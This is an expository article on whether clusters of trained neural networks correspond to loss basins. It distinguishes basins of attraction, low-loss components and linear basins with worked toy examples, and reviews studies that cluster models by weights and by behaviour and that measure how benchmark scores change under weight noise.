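# Do clusters of trained models correspond to loss basins? The evidence, and the training data needed to decide

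## Trained models as points, and what "loss basin" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so one can picture the loss as a height above the space of all settings, with hills, valleys and hollows. Researchers call this the loss landscape, and a "loss basin" is, loosely, one of the hollows. The term is common in work on how networks train and on how to merge several networks into one, but its meaning varies from paper to paper.

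The shift matters most when researchers compare many trained networks at once. If they train a hundred copies of one network with different random choices and measure how far apart the finished copies lie, the copies may well fall into two or three groups. Training may have found two or three basins, but the groups only show where these hundred runs stopped. A basin, in the dynamical systems sense, also depends on where training would go from starts that nobody tried.

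### How training produces a point

In the simplest networks, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function and sends the result to the next layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. If there are d of them, a list w of their values describes the network completely, and that list is a point in d-dimensional space. The dimension is large even for small networks. For example, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) trains a 266,000-parameter version of LeNet, a network that recognises handwritten digits.

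Write f_w(x) for the output of the network with weights w on input x. With N training examples, each an input xᵢ and a right answer yᵢ, the training loss is the average

L(w) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the miss on a single example. The loss surface is L as a function of w. It belongs to one architecture and one dataset, and if either changes, the surface is a different one.

Gradient descent lowers L in steps. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the other way:

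w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇L(w_t).

η is the learning rate, or step size. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) shows that a small enough η makes the loss fall at every step where the gradient is not zero, while a large η can make a step overshoot the minimum. Theorists often study the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, in which w moves continuously downhill.

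With millions of examples, the full gradient takes too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but each estimate is off by some error, called minibatch noise. One pass through all the data is an epoch.

A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. It fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples, though researchers often use a separate seed for each. A run's trajectory is the sequence of states the model passes through during training, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved along the way. The finished model is the last state on the trajectory.

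A single weight is enough to show nearly everything that can go wrong with the word "basin". Take the model f_w(x) = w²x and one training example, the input 1 with the right answer 1, and let ℓ be the squared error. Then

L(w) = (w² − 1)².

The graph is a double well. The loss is zero at w = −1 and w = +1, and rises to a peak of 1 between them, at w = 0. All numbers for this example and its variants were calculated by hand from the formulas, not taken from a published experiment.

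Minibatch noise can also determine which well a run ends up in. Suppose there are two training examples, A with loss (w² − 1)² + w and B with loss (w² − 1)² − w. Their average is the same double well. Suppose training starts at w = 0.02, near the top of the hill, with learning rate 0.2 and one example per step. If A comes first, the weight is about −0.09 after one epoch. If B comes first, it is about +0.21. If each run keeps its order in later epochs, the first moves into the left well and the second into the right. Neither run settles completely, because the slopes of A and B at the bottom of each well cancel only on average. The runs differ only in the order of the two examples, which is set by the seed.

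### Weight space, function space and clusters

A trained model can be treated as a point in weight space, given by its list of weights, or in function space, given by its list of outputs on a fixed set of inputs. "Model space" is a general term for both. Many weight settings can compute the same function, so models at different points in weight space can be at the same point in function space.

The double well has this property. With f_w(x) = w²x, the weights −1 and +1 are a distance of 2 apart in weight space, but both give the function f(x) = x, so they are a single point in function space. If the model is instead f_w(x) = w²x + w(1 − x), the output on the training input 1 is still w², so the loss surface is unchanged. But the output on the input 0 is now w, so the two solutions give −1 and +1 there. The same loss surface can therefore correspond to one group in function space or two, depending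 on the model and on the inputs the researcher uses to compare solutions.

Straight-line (Euclidean) distance is a common way to compare real networks in weight space. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained image classifiers on clip art. Two models that started from the same pre-trained weights ended about 178 apart, while two that started from random weights ended about 822 apart. To compare classifiers in function space, Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, use churn, the fraction of inputs on which two classifiers predict different classes. They also point out that repeated runs of a training procedure may end at scattered points in weight space and still produce the same function.

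A cluster, or empirical stratum, is a group of models that lie closer to one another than to the rest under some stated distance. "Stratum" here means a group found in data and is unrelated to the strata of geometry, which are the smooth pieces that make up a set with corners or crossings. Finding a cluster requires a table of distances but not the loss.

### The basin of attraction

Let Φ stand for one step of a stated training procedure, and Φᵗ for t steps in a row. Let A be a set of final states. The basin of attraction of A is

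B(A) = { w₀ : Φᵗ(w₀) approaches A as t grows }.

In words, it is the set of all starting weights that the procedure carries to A. Ly and Gong give a version of this for a general map, in which every point that the trajectory keeps returning to must lie in A. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, define the basin of a single stationary point, where the gradient vanishes, and include the step size in the map's notation, GD_η. The double well shows why the step size belongs in the definition.

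Under gradient flow, a weight that starts at w = 1.6 moves towards +1, slowing as the slope flattens, and never passes it. Every positive start ends at +1 and every negative start at −1, so the basins of attraction are the two halves of the line, separated by the top of the hill at w = 0.

Gradient descent with learning rate 0.2 reaches the other minimum on the same surface from the same start. The slope at 1.6 is 4 · 1.6 · (1.6² − 1), or about 9.98, so the first step is about 2.00 long and takes the weight to −0.40, on the far side of the hill. The weight then moves to −0.66 and −0.96 and settles at −1 after a few small swings. With learning rate 0.05, it goes to 1.10, 1.05 and 1.03 and settles at +1. For this start, the switch between minima comes at a learning rate of about 0.16, above which the first step crosses zero.

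At learning rate 0.2 the whole map of starts looks like this:

| Start w₀ | Where gradient descent ends |
|---|---|
| between 0 and 1.5 | +1 |
| between 1.5 and about 1.81 | −1 |
| between about 1.81 and 1.86 | +1 |
| from there to about 1.87 | alternating bands, ever narrower |
| above √3.5, about 1.87 | nowhere: the weight grows without limit |

Negative starting points give the mirror image. The basin of attraction of +1 therefore includes the negative numbers from about −1.81 to −1.5, and it is not one connected piece. A basin of attraction depends on the training procedure as well as the surface.

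Liang and Montúfar prove a similar but stronger result for a standard model problem, writing a given number as a product of two factors (or, in general, a matrix as a product of two matrices). The one-weight double well is a slice of their problem. If both factors equal w, the target is 1 and the step size is 0.8 in their units, the updates are identical, and their formula for the edge of the region where training converges gives w² < 3.5, as in the table. In the full problem, starts arbitrarily close to that edge can end at solutions of any size the problem allows, or at a saddle point. When they add a penalty on large weights, the edge becomes a fractal. These theorems are about factorisation. For deep networks on real data, the evidence is experimental and comes from Liang and Montúfar's own tests and from Ly and Gong, who argue that basins of attraction may be "riddled", meaning that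 starts that lead to different outcomes lie arbitrarily close together.

The target A usually has to be a set, because the minima of large networks are rarely isolated. Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Stop Me Yet* that with K weights and N data points, and K much larger than N, the weights can move locally in at least K − N directions without changing the loss. SGD can also take the same starting weights to different endpoints. Frankle and colleagues write it as a function of the weights at some step and a draw u of the noise. One can fix u, which gives each order of the data its own basins, or let u vary and ask with what probability a start ends in A. In the two-example double well, the order of the examples determines which minimum a start at 0.02 reaches.

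### The low-loss component

The second meaning leaves training out. Pick a level c and keep only the weights whose loss is at most c:

S_c = { w : L(w) ≤ c }.

A low-loss component is a connected piece of S_c. Two models belong to the same component if a continuous path joins them without the loss rising above c. Petersen and Zech call a component that contains no global minimum a "spurious valley".

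For the double well with c = 0.25, there are two components, one from about 0.71 to 1.22 and its mirror image. They widen as c rises and merge at w = 0 when c reaches 1, leaving one component for c of 1 or more. So the number of basins, in this sense, depends on the level chosen.

The start at 1.6 has a loss of about 2.43, so it lies in neither component at c = 0.25. Training normally starts at high loss, so a low-loss component is a region where runs end, while a basin of attraction also includes the points they come from. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, make the same distinction. They reserve "basin" for the entire region that flows towards a low-loss region and call the low-loss surroundings of a single model its neighbourhood. They also criticise an earlier definition by Huang and colleagues, in which a basin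 is the set of points in a neighbourhood of the minimum with loss below a cutoff, because it doesn't specify the neighbourhood. Jacobsen and colleagues use both notions in one formula, dividing each level set by basin of attraction.

### The linear basin

The third meaning replaces arbitrary paths with straight lines. The points on the line between models w₁ and w₂ are the weighted averages (1 − α)w₁ + αw₂, with α running from 0 to 1. The barrier on the line is the largest rise of the loss above the value interpolated from the two ends:

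b(w₁, w₂) = max over α of [ L((1 − α)w₁ + αw₂) − (1 − α)L(w₁) − αL(w₂) ].

A linear basin is a set of models in which every pair has a barrier below a small tolerance. In the double well, the barrier between −1 and +1 is 1, the full height of the hill. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) studies methods that combine networks directly in weight space. Barriers matter for such methods because the midpoint of the line between two models, α = ½, is their average, and an average that lies on a hill has high loss.

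Definitions differ in detail. Frankle and colleagues work with the error rate instead of the loss and subtract the mean of the two ends from the highest point on the line. If the ends have losses 0 and 0.2 and the line climbs steadily from one to the other, their formula gives 0.1 where the interpolated one gives 0. For models of equal quality the two agree. They test 30 evenly spaced values of α and count two networks as linearly connected when the rise is under 2 percentage points. (Some authors use a stricter relative, the convexity gap, which looks for the largest barrier on any stretch of the line.)

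With one weight a straight line is the only way across. A second weight changes that. Take

L(u, v) = (u² + v² − 1)².

Along the axis v = 0, this loss is the same double well as before. But the minima now form a circle, and the loss stays at zero along the circle from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The two models are therefore in the same low-loss component at every level c. They are still in different linear basins, because the straight line between them has a barrier of 1.

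The ring also shows why one has to test every pair. Two models on it that are 60 degrees apart have a barrier of about 0.06, and two that are 120 degrees apart have a barrier of about 0.56. With a tolerance of 0.1, a model at 0 degrees is linearly connected to one at 60, and that one is linearly connected to one at 120, but the models at 0 and 120 are not linearly connected to each other. Linear connection is not always transitive, so "the linear basin of this model" is well defined only on surfaces where it is.

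The ring can also produce clusters with no loss barrier separating them. Under gradient flow, each run moves straight in or out towards the circle and keeps its starting angle. If half the runs start near 0 degrees and half near 40, the finished models form two tight clusters. The barrier on the straight line between their centres is about 0.01, and the path around the circle has none. The clusters are real, but they result from the choice of starting points.

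Neyshabur and colleagues give a reason to define basins by straight lines rather than by arbitrary paths. They note that the literature often uses "basin" loosely for any region of low loss, and that earlier work had found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks. If such paths join every pair, all the good models belong to one low-loss component, so it can't be used to sort them into groups. They therefore define a basin as a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, with two further properties: the loss deviates by at most ε on average across the set, and just beyond the edge it is higher by at least 2ε on average. This definition is stricter than that of a linear basin because it constrains the loss throughout a region and just outside it, not only at the trained models being compared and along the lines between them.

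*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "basin" more loosely. There, a model has a "σ-basin" on a benchmark if adding random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight hardly lowers its score on average. In the double well, noise of size 0.1 around w = 1 raises the loss from 0 to about 0.04. A σ-basin measures how much disturbance a single model tolerates, so two models can both have wide σ-basins with a hill between them.

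### What data each claim needs

Since the meanings differ, so does the evidence. Only the basin of attraction involves training.

| Claim about a group of models | Data needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It is a cluster | Final weights, or outputs on a fixed set of inputs | Outside models that lie as close as the members do |
| It is a linear basin | Final weights, architecture, and the data that define the loss | One pair with a barrier above the tolerance |
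| It lies in one low-loss component | The same, plus a level c and a search over curved paths | A proof that every path between two members rises above c |
| It lies in one basin of attraction, for a stated procedure | Architecture, data, optimiser, learning rates and source of noise, with runs from known starts | A member whose start the procedure carries to a different final set |

The tests are not equally decisive. Measuring the loss along the straight line between two models takes little compute and shows whether a barrier separates them, apart from a small chance of missing a narrow spike between the sampled points. Finding a low-loss path proves that two models are in the same low-loss component, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they are in different components, because the search may have been poor.

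Finished models alone cannot determine a basin of attraction, however many there are. Suppose a researcher has a thousand double-well models, half at −1 and half at +1, and knows L exactly. The researcher then knows that the barrier is 1 and what the low-loss components are at every level. But whether a model that starts at 1.6 ends up at −1 or +1 still depends on the learning rate, which is not in the formula for L or the finished weights.

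## How clusters of models are found and what they show

To sort trained models into groups, researchers choose which models to include, how to represent each one as a vector (a list of numbers), how to measure distance between vectors, and which clustering algorithm to run. They should then check whether the same groups come back when the data or the distance changes a little. Two studies of language models, one of weights and one of behaviour, show how much the results depend on these choices.

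### Grouping by weights

In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 120 million weights. That is, they continued its training on smaller datasets, each for one task. Their main clustering experiment used 12 English text-classification datasets, with 20 seeds for each. (The paper gives a total of 280 models, though 12 times 20 is 240.) The seed fixed the order of the data and the starting weights of the classification head, the small last layer that turns the model's internal representation into a label. All other weights started from the same pre-trained values.

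Gueta and colleagues represented each model by its task vector, which is its final weights minus the pre-trained weights. This gives how far and in which direction each weight moved. They compared task vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. Suppose three models have task vectors (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1). By straight-line distance, the first is closer to the third (about 1.4) than to the second (2). By angle, the first two point in the same direction and the third is at 90 degrees to both. Gueta and colleagues found no clear clusters when they used straight-line distance. They think this is probably because weights grow during training for reasons unrelated to the data.

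They grouped the models with spectral clustering, which treats the models as a network, with stronger links between more similar models, and cuts it where the links are weak into a chosen number of pieces, k. They set k to 12, the number of datasets, and the groups matched the datasets with 98% accuracy. With k = 3 and models from three families of tasks (topic, sentiment, and inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another), the accuracy was 90%. A fourth family, of datasets made from Twitter posts, did not separate well from the others. Models fine-tuned on between 200 and 3,000 examples still grouped by dataset, so the amount of data did not explain the groups.

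The evidence so far does not involve the loss. To compare the loss across models with different heads, Gueta and colleagues removed each model's head, froze the remaining weights, trained a new head on the target dataset and measured the loss on test data. They then tested random weighted averages of the models in a group, which no training run had produced. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the first kind of model had a loss at least as low as the second. MNLI is one of the inference datasets.

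| Group | Outside models | Members against outsiders | Averages against outsiders | Averages against members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on MNLI | Fine-tuned on other datasets | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuned on any inference dataset | Fine-tuned on other tasks | 75.3% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Fine-tuned on any of the 12 datasets | Pre-trained weights shifted at random by a typical task vector's length | 89.8% | 100% | 90% |

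The points inside a region therefore perform well, and often better than the fine-tuned models around them. But the samples are small. The MNLI group has five models and five averages, so 88% is 22 of 25 comparisons. When Gueta and colleagues extended the line between two models past either end, the loss soon rose steeply. They conclude that each region is a convex basin.

In the terms defined earlier, this is good evidence for a linear basin, with the loss measured on test data after refitting the head. It doesn't show whether the region is a basin of attraction, because nobody restarted training from other points. Each of the 12 datasets has its own training loss and one cluster, so the clusters can't be 12 basins of a single training loss.

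### Grouping by behaviour

In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025) compared 1,018 language models without looking at their weights. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in a text x gives the text's probability, p(x), and the logarithm of p(x) is the log-likelihood, ℓ(x). Oyama and colleagues computed ℓ(x) for every model on the same 10,000 passages, each about 1,000 bytes long, from the Pile, a large public collection of text. This gave each model a vector of 10,000 numbers.

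They chose this vector because distances between such vectors estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) = Σ pᵢ(x) · log( pᵢ(x) / pⱼ(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is the average of δ = ℓᵢ(x) − ℓⱼ(x) over texts that model i would generate. In coding terms, it measures the extra length needed to encode those texts with a code designed for model j.

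No one can sum over all texts, but there is a shortcut for models that are not too different. Since the probabilities of model j add up to 1, the average of e^(−δ) over the texts of model i is exactly 1. If δ is small, that forces the average of δ to be about half its variance. Oyama and colleagues estimate the variance from the 10,000 passages. They subtract each model's own mean from its vector, then subtract the average vector of all the models, and call the result qᵢ. With N passages,

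2 · KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) ≈ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / N.

The right-hand side is a squared straight-line distance. The formula relies on both models being close to the distribution the passages come from. Oyama and colleagues tested it on 287 models that split text into tokens the same way, and the squared distances correlated at 0.904 with a stand-in for the KL divergence. For one pair of models, a token-level version correlated at 0.893 with the exact KL divergence. A high correlation shows that the estimates are mostly in the right order, but their sizes could still be wrong.

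On the resulting map, models of the same type, such as Llama 2 or Mistral, lie near one another, as do models specialised in code. Oyama and colleagues also ran hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups to build a tree and does not fix the number of clusters. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measures typical distances in this space and traces training checkpoints through it. The figures below are medians, except for the first.

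| Pair of models | KL divergence, bits per byte of text |
|---|---|
| Same design and data, different seeds (Pythia, 410 million weights) | about 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any types | 2.2 |

Rounding a model's weights moves it about as far as fine-tuning does, even though rounding involves no training. So a gap of 0.4 between two groups does not necessarily mean that training reached two different outcomes.

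Both studies plot their groups with t-SNE, which turns long vectors into points on a flat picture and tries to keep neighbours together. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that you can't tell from a t-SNE picture how well separated the groups are, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the output unchanged. Suppose any two members of the same group are 1 apart and any two members of different groups are 2 apart. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to about 10.05 and 10.20, so the groups are barely separated, but the picture stays the same. Gueta and colleagues clustered the full vectors, so their 98% does not depend on t-SNE. For the map of 1,018 models, the measured distances are better evidence than the coloured regions.

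### What else could produce the groups

Calling clusters of models "basins" implies that the shape of the loss surface separates them. Clusters can form in at least five other ways, and a study has to rule these out.

Fine-tuned models can also cluster because they share a starting checkpoint. Gueta and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second version of RoBERTa-base that other researchers had pre-trained separately. The models now grouped by starting checkpoint, regardless of the dataset they were fine-tuned on, perhaps because fine-tuning changes the weights much less than pre-training does. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other language models. It builds a profile of each model by clustering the singular values of its weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs. This profile depends on the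 pre-trained model, regardless of the fine-tuning data.

A direct test can check whether two models share an ancestor. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so two networks that started from independent random weights are unlikely to have similar units in the same positions. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match each unit of one model to the most similar unit of the other and measure how closely the matching follows the original order. For independent models the matching is a random shuffle, which gives an exact p-value. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs, even when one model had trained on a further 750 billion tokens after the split. If every pair within a group is related and no pair across groups is, ancestry is enough to explain the grouping. Experimenters can address this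 confound by training on each dataset from several independent starts.

Shared training data can also produce clusters that don't correspond to basins. Suppose half the models minimise (w − 1)² and the other half minimise (w + 1)², because their datasets differ. The finished models form two tight clusters, at +1 and −1, but each loss has only one basin and no barrier between −1 and +1. The test of Zhu and colleagues can't detect this, because it counts two models as independent if their initial weights were, even when they learned from the same data. Training data can also affect the behavioural map through the choice of passages. These passages come from the Pile, and models pre-trained on the Pile gave them higher likelihoods than the models' benchmark scores would suggest. Recomputing the map on texts from other sources would help check for this effect. Kishino and colleagues found that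 different random samples from the Pile gave very similar distances, but they did not try other kinds of text. A stricter check is to fix the starting weights and the dataset, vary only the seed, and see whether any groups remain.

The choice of models also affects the map. Oyama and colleagues took the most downloaded models with 1 to 13 billion weights from a public leaderboard that closed in June 2024, and added 18 from DeepSeek. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models of all kinds on Hugging Face, the site where most such models appear. Judging by metadata and documentation, they found that models in the same family resemble one another, and that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to be more alike than parent and child. A popular parent can therefore fill a region of the map with near-copies. For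 example, the nearest neighbour of Llama 3 8B on the map is a re-upload of it, at a distance of 0.000005 bits per byte.

A gap between groups may also exist because nobody released a model there. Oyama and colleagues made 36 models by mixing the weights of Llama 2 7B, its chat version and Vicuna, another chat model, in different proportions. In log-likelihood space, these models formed a regular grid that filled the gap between the three originals. Removing near-duplicates, drawing equal numbers of models from each family and clustering again would test whether the selection of models explains the groups. Training a new set of models by a rule fixed in advance would be a better test.

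The clusters may also be an artifact of the algorithm, because spectral clustering and k-means return k groups from any data, including pure noise. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, applied clustering to simulated points from a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. A standard test then showed "significant" differences between the groups far too often, because clustering puts dissimilar points in different groups. Using held-out data does not automatically fix this. If a bell curve is cut at its middle, the average of each half lies 0.8 standard deviations from the centre, and new points assigned to the nearer half show the same difference.

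Gao and colleagues instead compute a p-value that accounts for how the clusters were found. It is the probability that the gap between the averages would be at least this large by chance, among datasets that would have produced the same clusters. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the method to k-means. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) handles noise of unknown size and shape, and its examples include text embeddings. These tests assume Gaussian data, but model vectors will often not be Gaussian. Oyama and colleagues, for example, clip the lowest 2% of their log-likelihoods. In simulations with 5% of the entries cut off at zero, the 2026 tests wrongly rejected at most 7.1% of true null hypotheses after k-means.

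Noise is not a plausible explanation for the 12 groups Gueta and colleagues found, because the algorithm did not use the dataset labels and a random partition would not match them 98% of the time. But the match does not show that 12 is the natural number of groups, since the researchers chose it in advance. A common way to choose the number of clusters, k, is to test stability by removing some models or adding noise, clustering again, and counting how many models change group. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, notes that this count tends to rise with k even for data without clusters, so it should be compared with the count for structureless data. Even a very stable answer can be wrong. For example, if two of three true clusters are close together, k = 2 will merge those two every time.

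The hardest possibility to exclude is that the clustering has split a continuum in two. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) builds on a test that compares the data with a single Gaussian cloud, which may be stretched in some directions. The test splits the data into two groups and divides the squared spread within the groups by the total squared spread. It then does the same for many clouds simulated from a Gaussian fitted to the data. The method suits collections of models because it works with few points in many dimensions.

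In one dimension, a Gaussian cut at its middle scores about 0.36, two very tight groups score near 0, and points spread evenly along a line score 0.25. With enough points, the test will therefore reject a single Gaussian for evenly spread points, even though there is no gap between groups. A rejection alone therefore doesn't show that the data has two clusters.

A better test here is to fix the groups and the boundary between them, train more models by the same procedure with new seeds, and count how many fall in the gap. If the gap fills up, the original groups were part of a continuum. If it stays empty as the number of runs grows, the procedure rarely produces models there, though this doesn't explain why.

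All these checks are worth repeating with another distance. Gueta and colleagues found weight clusters when they used angles but not when they used straight-line distances, so the clusters are less robust than they look. Their results on averaged models don't depend on this choice, because they use the loss measured along a line between two models. Other researchers cluster models by the convexity gap, a distance computed from the loss itself.

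### Models that do not share a loss surface

Even a group that passes every check can't be a basin in weight space if its members have different architectures, because each architecture has its own loss surface. A model with 7 billion weights and one with 13 billion are points in different spaces, so there is no line or path between them along which to measure a barrier, and no training step leads from one space to the other. Two architectures with the same number of weights have the same problem, because the same position in their lists of weights could belong to different parts of the two networks. Saying that two models lie in the same basin is therefore meaningless for most pairs on a map that includes Llama, Falcon, BLOOM and many others.

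Models with the same architecture but different training losses share a weight space but not a loss surface. In the example of the two bowls, the weight −1 minimizes one loss but has a loss of 4 on the other. We can still choose a single loss and test whether a barrier separates the models on it, as Gueta and colleagues do when they refit the heads and test every model on the same target. The result then holds for that loss, which some of the models never trained on. A basin of attraction also requires a single training procedure, which models trained on different losses don't share.

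Networks that differ only in width, the number of units per layer, are a partial exception. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the landscape of a wide network contains all the critical points (points of zero gradient) of narrower ones. For instance, copying a unit and dividing its output weight between the two copies leaves the function unchanged. Any division works, so one narrow network corresponds to many points in the wide network's landscape, and a minimum may become a saddle there. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses function-preserving transformations to bring image models of different widths into one space, and measures the loss between them. In such cases the question is meaningful, but only relative to the chosen transformation.

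In all other cases, the clusters support only a claim about function space, which is that models in a group give more similar outputs to one another than to the rest on the inputs tested. This comparison works even when the models have different architectures. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) placed 151,407 snapshots of image classifiers, with several architectures and training methods, in one space of predictions. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure of the distances between the snapshots, which lay along a common thin surface. Different architectures took distinguishable routes along it. Models can therefore form a continuum in function space instead of separate clusters.

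A claim about function space can be useful without mentioning basins. Oyama and colleagues used models' positions on the map to predict their average scores on six benchmarks. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.953, even though no model type appeared in both the training and test data.

Loss barriers, however, do not exist in function space, where one interpolates between models' output probabilities instead of their weights. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. Averaging the two outputs gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of only 0.69. Because the negative logarithm is convex, a mixture of two models' output probabilities never has a higher loss than the same mixture of their losses. The barrier is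 therefore zero for every pair of models, whichever clusters they belong to. Barriers can arise when one interpolates weights because a network's outputs do not change linearly with its weights.

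## Measuring the loss around one model and between two

Researchers measure the loss surface near trained models by perturbing the weights of one model, following the straight line between two, or searching for a curved path between them. All three methods need only the architecture, the final weights and some data, so anyone can apply them to published models. Papers use the word "basin" when the loss stays low in any of these tests, although it often stays low in one and rises in another.

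### Adding noise to one model

We can disturb a model with weights w by moving it a step of size α along a direction δ in weight space, then measuring the loss at w + αδ. There are too many directions to try them all, so researchers usually pick one at random, drawing each entry of δ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The typical change to a single weight is then α.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues did this to the chat versions of three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and to six sizes of Qwen2.5. They tested each disturbed model on benchmarks for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests, scoring each answer 1 if it was right (or safe) and 0 if it wasn't. The scores hardly changed up to a certain amount of noise and then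 collapsed. For Qwen2.5 7B, the safety score stayed at 1 up to α = 0.001, and the mathematics and general scores stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to 0.0015. Larger models tolerated more noise. The stable region was nearly twice as wide at 32 billion weights as at 7 billion, and at 0.5 billion the surface did not look like a basin.

Chen and colleagues write that the surface "literally forms basins". Their coding scores for Qwen2.5 7B fit that description less well:

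| α, in thousandths | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0 |

This is a slope followed by a cliff.

Whether the floor is flat also depends on how one scores the model. Suppose a benchmark counts the double-well model as right whenever its output, w², is within 0.5 of the right answer, 1. This cut-off makes the score 1 for every w between about 0.71 and 1.22 and 0 just outside that range, even though the loss (w² − 1)² curves upwards from w = 1 in both directions.

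Real models behave similarly. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5 7B by likelihood instead of correct answers, the surface was smooth. They also pre-trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights and measured its ordinary loss under noise. The loss rose from 3.05 to 3.07 at α = 0.005 and to 3.13 at α = 0.01, so doubling the noise quadrupled the rise, as it would in a rounded bowl. By α = 0.03 the loss was 6.08.

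Chen and colleagues argue that the flat floor is more than an effect of the cut-off, because models disturbed by noise often word their answers differently but still get them right. This is a good reason to think moderate noise leaves the capability intact. But pre-training minimizes the likelihood loss rather than the number of wrong answers on a benchmark, so the training loss may not be flat where the score is.

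### Most directions and the worst direction

A few random directions might not be representative, so Chen and colleagues tested many and computed a statistical bound. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of directions around Qwen2.5 7B leave its safety score unchanged at the noise level they chose. They call this the "most-case" landscape. They then used gradient steps to search for the most damaging direction of the same length. Every score collapsed along that direction at the smallest step they plotted.

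Both results can hold because weight space has so many dimensions. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to each of d weights moves the model a distance of about σ√d, which is about 251 for σ = 0.003 and 7 billion weights. But the model typically moves only 0.003 along any one fixed direction, such as the direction of a second model.

This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Chen and colleagues compare the figure of 251 with the distances that real models move in fine-tuning:

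| Pair of models | Distance between their weights |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before and after fine-tuning on harmful prompts | 0.071 |
| The same, on the Alpaca instruction data, at the higher of two learning rates | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official fine-tuned version | 152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B and a fine-tuned version from DeepSeek | 359 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 1,821 |

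They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning stays inside the basin, but one of their fine-tuned models, at a distance of 359, is too far away by that standard. More importantly, the comparison uses only lengths, and the worst-case result shows that direction matters more. Moving the weights in the direction of fine-tuning on harmful prompts lowered the safety score quickly while the other scores held steady, even though that kind of training had moved the weights less than any other in the table.

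Noise tests do support one guarantee that covers every direction. Let G(w) be the average benchmark score of the model after adding noise of standard deviation σ. Because the score always lies between 0 and 1, averaging over the noise limits how fast G can change:

|G(w′) − G(w)| ≤ ‖w′ − w‖ / (√(2π) · σ).

With σ = 0.003, the right-hand side reaches 1 at a distance of about 0.0075, and beyond that the bound allows any score at all. A sharper version reaches about 0.01. Every fine-tuned model in the table lies outside that radius. (The paper's appendix gives σ as 0.03 for the same calculation. That would stretch the guarantee tenfold, which is still far too short for the ordinary fine-tuned models.)

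### The volume of a neighbourhood

A more ambitious measure combines all directions into a single number. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of a model's neighbourhood. They go out from the model in a direction u until its behaviour has changed by more than a small tolerance, and call that distance r(u). The neighbourhood contains every point that one can reach this way along a straight line. In n dimensions its volume is

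V = Vₙ · average of r(u)ⁿ over all directions u,

where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

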